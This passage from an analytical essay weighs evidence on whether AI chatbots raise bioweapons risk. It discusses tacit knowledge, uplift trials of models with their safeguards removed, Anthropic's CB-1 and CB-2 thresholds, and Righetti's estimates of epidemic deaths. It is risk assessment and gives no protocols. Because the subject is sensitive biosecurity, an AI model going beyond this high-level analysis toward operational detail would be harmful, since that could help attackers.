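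Sarin also makes it hard to blame the organization alone, because the same leader, hierarchy and secrecy produced a chemical weapon that killed people. Something about biology, or about how well the people doing it were suited to it, must also have mattered. Danzig argued that a suitably trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, whereas working with bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". His argument supports Marshall and Juelich's point about the wrong experts, but it also supports the view that living organisms are especially difficult for a terrorist group to work with.

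Bleek's verdict that the new information gives "grounds for both comfort and concern" seems about right. He found the cult's approach often bungling, but thought later groups might be less inept. He also stressed that Aum kept trying after repeated failures, and warned that a failed attack may be a sign of more successful ones to come.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is a form of tacit knowledge. A person can read every published paper on a technique and still be unable to make it work. If the more dangerous biological agents require tacit knowledge, and people can acquire it only in laboratories and from colleagues, then a chatbot that answers questions removes only part of the barrier.

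The dispute over tacit knowledge predates chatbots. In 2013 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* carried an article on its role in the spread of nuclear weapons. The best-known case for taking the barrier seriously in biology is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University. She argues that outsiders underestimate the practical difficulties, which she takes to include organization and management. In her view, a successful program's knowledge is held by a team that has worked together for years, so it can't easily be transferred through a stolen document or a single recruit. Aum's poor organization would then be an example of the barrier, whereas Marshall and Juelich see it as a reason to discount the cult's failure.

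Brent and McKelvey expect AI models to put much of this know-how into words, and they think the barrier is overrated. They argue that safety assessments of AI models that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier can create a false sense of security, which makes the use of biological weapons more likely. They want tests that cover everything a technical project needs to succeed, but add that better tests may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

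The part of Brent and McKelvey's argument most open to challenge is their historical example, the Norwegian who made his own explosives. His success is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult technical work alone, but making explosives is chemistry, and the Aum cult managed chemistry and still failed at biology. Brent and McKelvey support the step from explosives to living organisms with a separate biological test case, so their argument does not rest on the analogy alone.

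*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit SecureBio, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Jia and six colleagues, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, object to the term "tacit knowledge" because it lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. A supervised beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days, but learning to work out why an experiment has failed in a way that no manual describes can take years. Jia and colleagues accept that this kind of expert judgment is a barrier for novices, but deny that basic laboratory skill is one. They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an engineering biology competition open to high-schoolers.

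These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret, since most of those students had teachers, equipment and no reason to hide.

SecureBio's argument has much in common with the sceptics' argument about crude attacks. Jia and colleagues maintain that the simplest misuse of biology needs only basic skills, which is close to what the sceptics infer from The Dalles. But while the sceptics conclude that AI adds little, Jia and colleagues conclude that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard and that biosecurity professionals rely on it too much.

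Both conclusions can be true, as with the different responses to The Dalles, because one is about how much AI changes the risk and the other is about how large the risk already is. But it would be inconsistent to argue both that the skills are easy to acquire without AI and that AI is dangerous mainly because it teaches them.

The disagreement is over which biological agents require only basic skills. If only mild ones do, SecureBio's premise adds little to what the attack in The Dalles already showed. A novice would still need expert judgment, which Jia and colleagues themselves call a legitimate barrier, to work with the deadlier ones. AI would then matter a great deal only if it could supply that judgment, not just explain the basics.

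## What tests of AI assistance show about the argument

Experiments can test some of the questions that the historical record doesn't settle. An uplift trial compares how people with and without AI perform on the same tasks. Usually both groups have the internet and only one has a chatbot. The difference between the groups' results estimates the uplift, and the results of the group without AI estimate the baseline.

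Such trials chiefly test the fourth premise of the argument about crude attacks, that AI mainly supplies knowledge. If people with AI get further at a laboratory bench, AI must supply more than facts. The group without AI gives some evidence on the third premise, because it shows how far people get with what is already online. But no uplift trial can measure how many people want to carry out an attack, or whether AI would lead more of them to try.

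The main published trials also involve harder work than the Rajneeshees did, so they test the general claim about AI but don't directly test the claim about crude attacks. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warn that uplift is hard to measure even for the harder work, because biological data are variable and tacit knowledge plays a role.

### Early studies of planning

The first experiments were small and tested only planning. In 2023 Soice and colleagues had three groups of three or four students use chatbots to explore how someone might carry out a biological attack. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class biological agents widely accessible. But they had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much the students could have found with a search engine.

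In a 2024 study, the research organization RAND randomly assigned 45 people, in groups, to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. The plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a similar study of its GPT-4 model with 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates. It also found no statistically significant benefit from using the model.

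*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the December 2024 review that summarizes these studies, called the research "nascent" and often speculative, and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. That was a fair reading of the evidence then. But a statistically insignificant result does not show that AI made no difference, and a study of 45 people would probably have detected only a large effect.

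According to the same review, one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on most of the studies. The consulting firm Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024 and later graded the next major trial, so much of the evidence on planning may depend on the judgment of a fairly small group of assessors.

### A larger effect on written plans

The next trial found a much larger effect. Anthropic reported it in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the company's safety tests of the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards.

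The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 2.53-fold. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 produced a 1.70-fold uplift, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced 1.53-fold in an earlier round. More capable models produced more uplift, which makes it less likely that the Opus 4 result was due to chance.

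Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that 5-fold or more would significantly increase it. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8-fold, but close enough that the company felt it could not rule out a dangerous level of help. It released the model with stronger protections as a precaution.

The ratio of scores in this trial could not have reached the upper figure. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who had AI would have produced only a 4-fold uplift. The same ceiling of 1/*p* limits how much AI can add to an easy attack.

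A score of 63% also does not mean a 63% chance of success. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every participant had at least one critical failure, although those with Claude had substantially fewer. Anthropic calls written plans an imperfect proxy because a real attacker would also need materials, persistence and tacit knowledge.

Few other companies have published anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, and evidently does not count OpenAI's earlier study of GPT-4.

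### Novices at the bench

Anthropic had also run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic procedures. The company saw no sign of uplift from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts think, though the pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to show much more than that.

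*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

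Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no scientific instructions. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each participant was in. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completing the three core tasks as their main measure of success.

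| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24–2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69–2.35 |
| "Typical" task, statistical model | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74–2.62 |

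Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The interval for the ratio runs from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling, so AI could have made no difference, hindered people or helped them quite a bit.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

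Cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory, was the only task with a statistically significant difference, and only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The researchers tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so one such result could easily arise by chance. But people with AI finished this task about six days sooner, which makes a real benefit somewhat more plausible.

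Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial provides stronger signs that AI helped participants make partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of one task. A novice who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the trial was too short to test this.

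The clearest sign that AI helped came on cell culture, where more than half of the control group succeeded, so AI could have raised the success rate at most about 1.8-fold. On the core tasks together, AI could in principle have raised the success rate 15-fold, but the completion rate showed no sign of benefit. These results therefore don't fit the most worrying pattern, in which AI helps most with difficult work. Success rates on difficult work have more room to rise, but that doesn't mean AI can raise them.

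The control group's results also bear on the dispute over tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but most novices managed it with the internet alone. That supports Jia and colleagues' view that basic laboratory skill is not much of a barrier. Very few novices completed the core tasks, which fits Jia and colleagues' other claim that more advanced judgment is a barrier.

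How people used the chatbots may partly explain why uplift was limited. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture than lighter users, so more use alone would probably not have overcome these limits.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up a workplace or combine the tasks into one project. This probably made success easier in both groups. The measured uplift could be larger or smaller than a real attacker would get, depending on how well AI helps with the missing stages.

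Much stronger models have appeared since the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits its newest models with solving two open problems in black hole physics. Success in physics doesn't show that a model can coach a beginner through lab work, but it makes the 2025 results a poor guide to what current models can do. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their estimates as a worst case.

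### Why both results can be right

The two results, a 2.53-fold uplift and no significant uplift, look contradictory. Differences between the models can't be the main explanation, because participants in the laboratory trial could also use Claude Opus 4.

Some of the trials tested written plans, and others tested laboratory work. A chatbot can improve a written plan directly because its output is also text. In the lab, a person has to understand the advice, carry it out by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Experts can often spot a bad answer, but novices may follow it and lose a week.

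The trials also differed in scoring: Anthropic's graders gave partial credit, whereas the laboratory trial mainly measured whether people finished. The results look much more alike when each trial is scored by the other's method. If only plans without a critical failure had counted as successes, both groups in Anthropic's trial would have scored zero. When Hong and colleagues counted individual steps in the laboratory trial, people with AI were usually ahead. AI helped people make progress in both trials, but neither trial demonstrated that it helped them complete the whole job.

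The fourth premise, that AI mainly supplies knowledge, was therefore a reasonable but incomplete description of mid-2025 models. They also seem to have provided some practical help, at least with a task that many novices could already do.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

Developers have to decide how to release a model long before anyone can finish a trial like this. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk into two levels, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

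An attack like the one in The Dalles appears to fall under neither CB-1 nor CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The 1984 attack killed nobody, so it falls well short of CB-1, and it doesn't fit CB-2 because it used an ordinary bacterium.

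A model could therefore help greatly with crude attacks without reaching either threshold. Setting the thresholds this way is defensible if crude attacks gain little from AI or do limited harm, but the thresholds provide no evidence that the argument about crude attacks is correct. Safeguards built for worse attacks may still block some requests related to crude ones. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, has strong biology safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, to organizations that apply for access.

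In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from the exercises behind that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts worked with the model on two demanding scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, while the estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without the model.

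These gains appear large, but they rest on estimates and participants' opinions rather than a comparison with people who lacked the model. However, no report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged what was new or important. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability before it happened. He also complains that Anthropic never specified what score would have crossed the threshold.

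In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic narrowed its CB-2 threshold from models that could significantly help attackers to models that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". He is right that the new threshold is harder to meet, because a model can be very useful to an attacker without replacing a world-class specialist.

### From test results to estimates of risk

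Even a precise uplift figure would not show how many people AI might put in danger. GovAI's report, written by Luca Righetti in 2025, is an attempt to make that conversion for one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. (Righetti is also a senior author of the laboratory trial.)

Righetti's model is a longer version of the expected-harm formula. It starts with the number of people in three groups: biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with science or engineering degrees, and others. It then accounts for the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He based his estimates on past cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a forecasting survey.

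He then asked what would happen if AI enabled another 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped people produce satisfactory attack plans. The table gives his central estimates, with 90% ranges in parentheses, and those of 11 reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records).

| Estimate | Without such AI | With such AI |
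|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers: chance of an epidemic per year | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

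The number of capable people rises 11-fold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about 7-fold. This is largely because most of the newly capable people come from groups that Righetti thinks are much less likely to try than specialists, though he assumes that AI would double the share of non-specialists who try, from about 3 to 6 per 100 million graduates a year.

The ranges are too wide to rely much on the central figures. The top of the range without AI, 1.4% a year, is higher than the central estimate with AI. Nobody has good data on how many people would try, because no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic this way. The reviewers' rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but they were commenting on Righetti's analysis, so their numbers are not independent of his.

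The estimates also assume no new safeguards and depend on AI crossing a threshold that mid-2025 models probably had not reached. In the laboratory trial, the AI group's completion rate for the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's. A rough 95% interval calculated from the trial's counts runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher, which excludes a 10-point gain. The participants were mostly undergraduates and had only eight weeks, so this is not quite the test Righetti had in mind. Nobody has published a comparable trial of late-2026 models.
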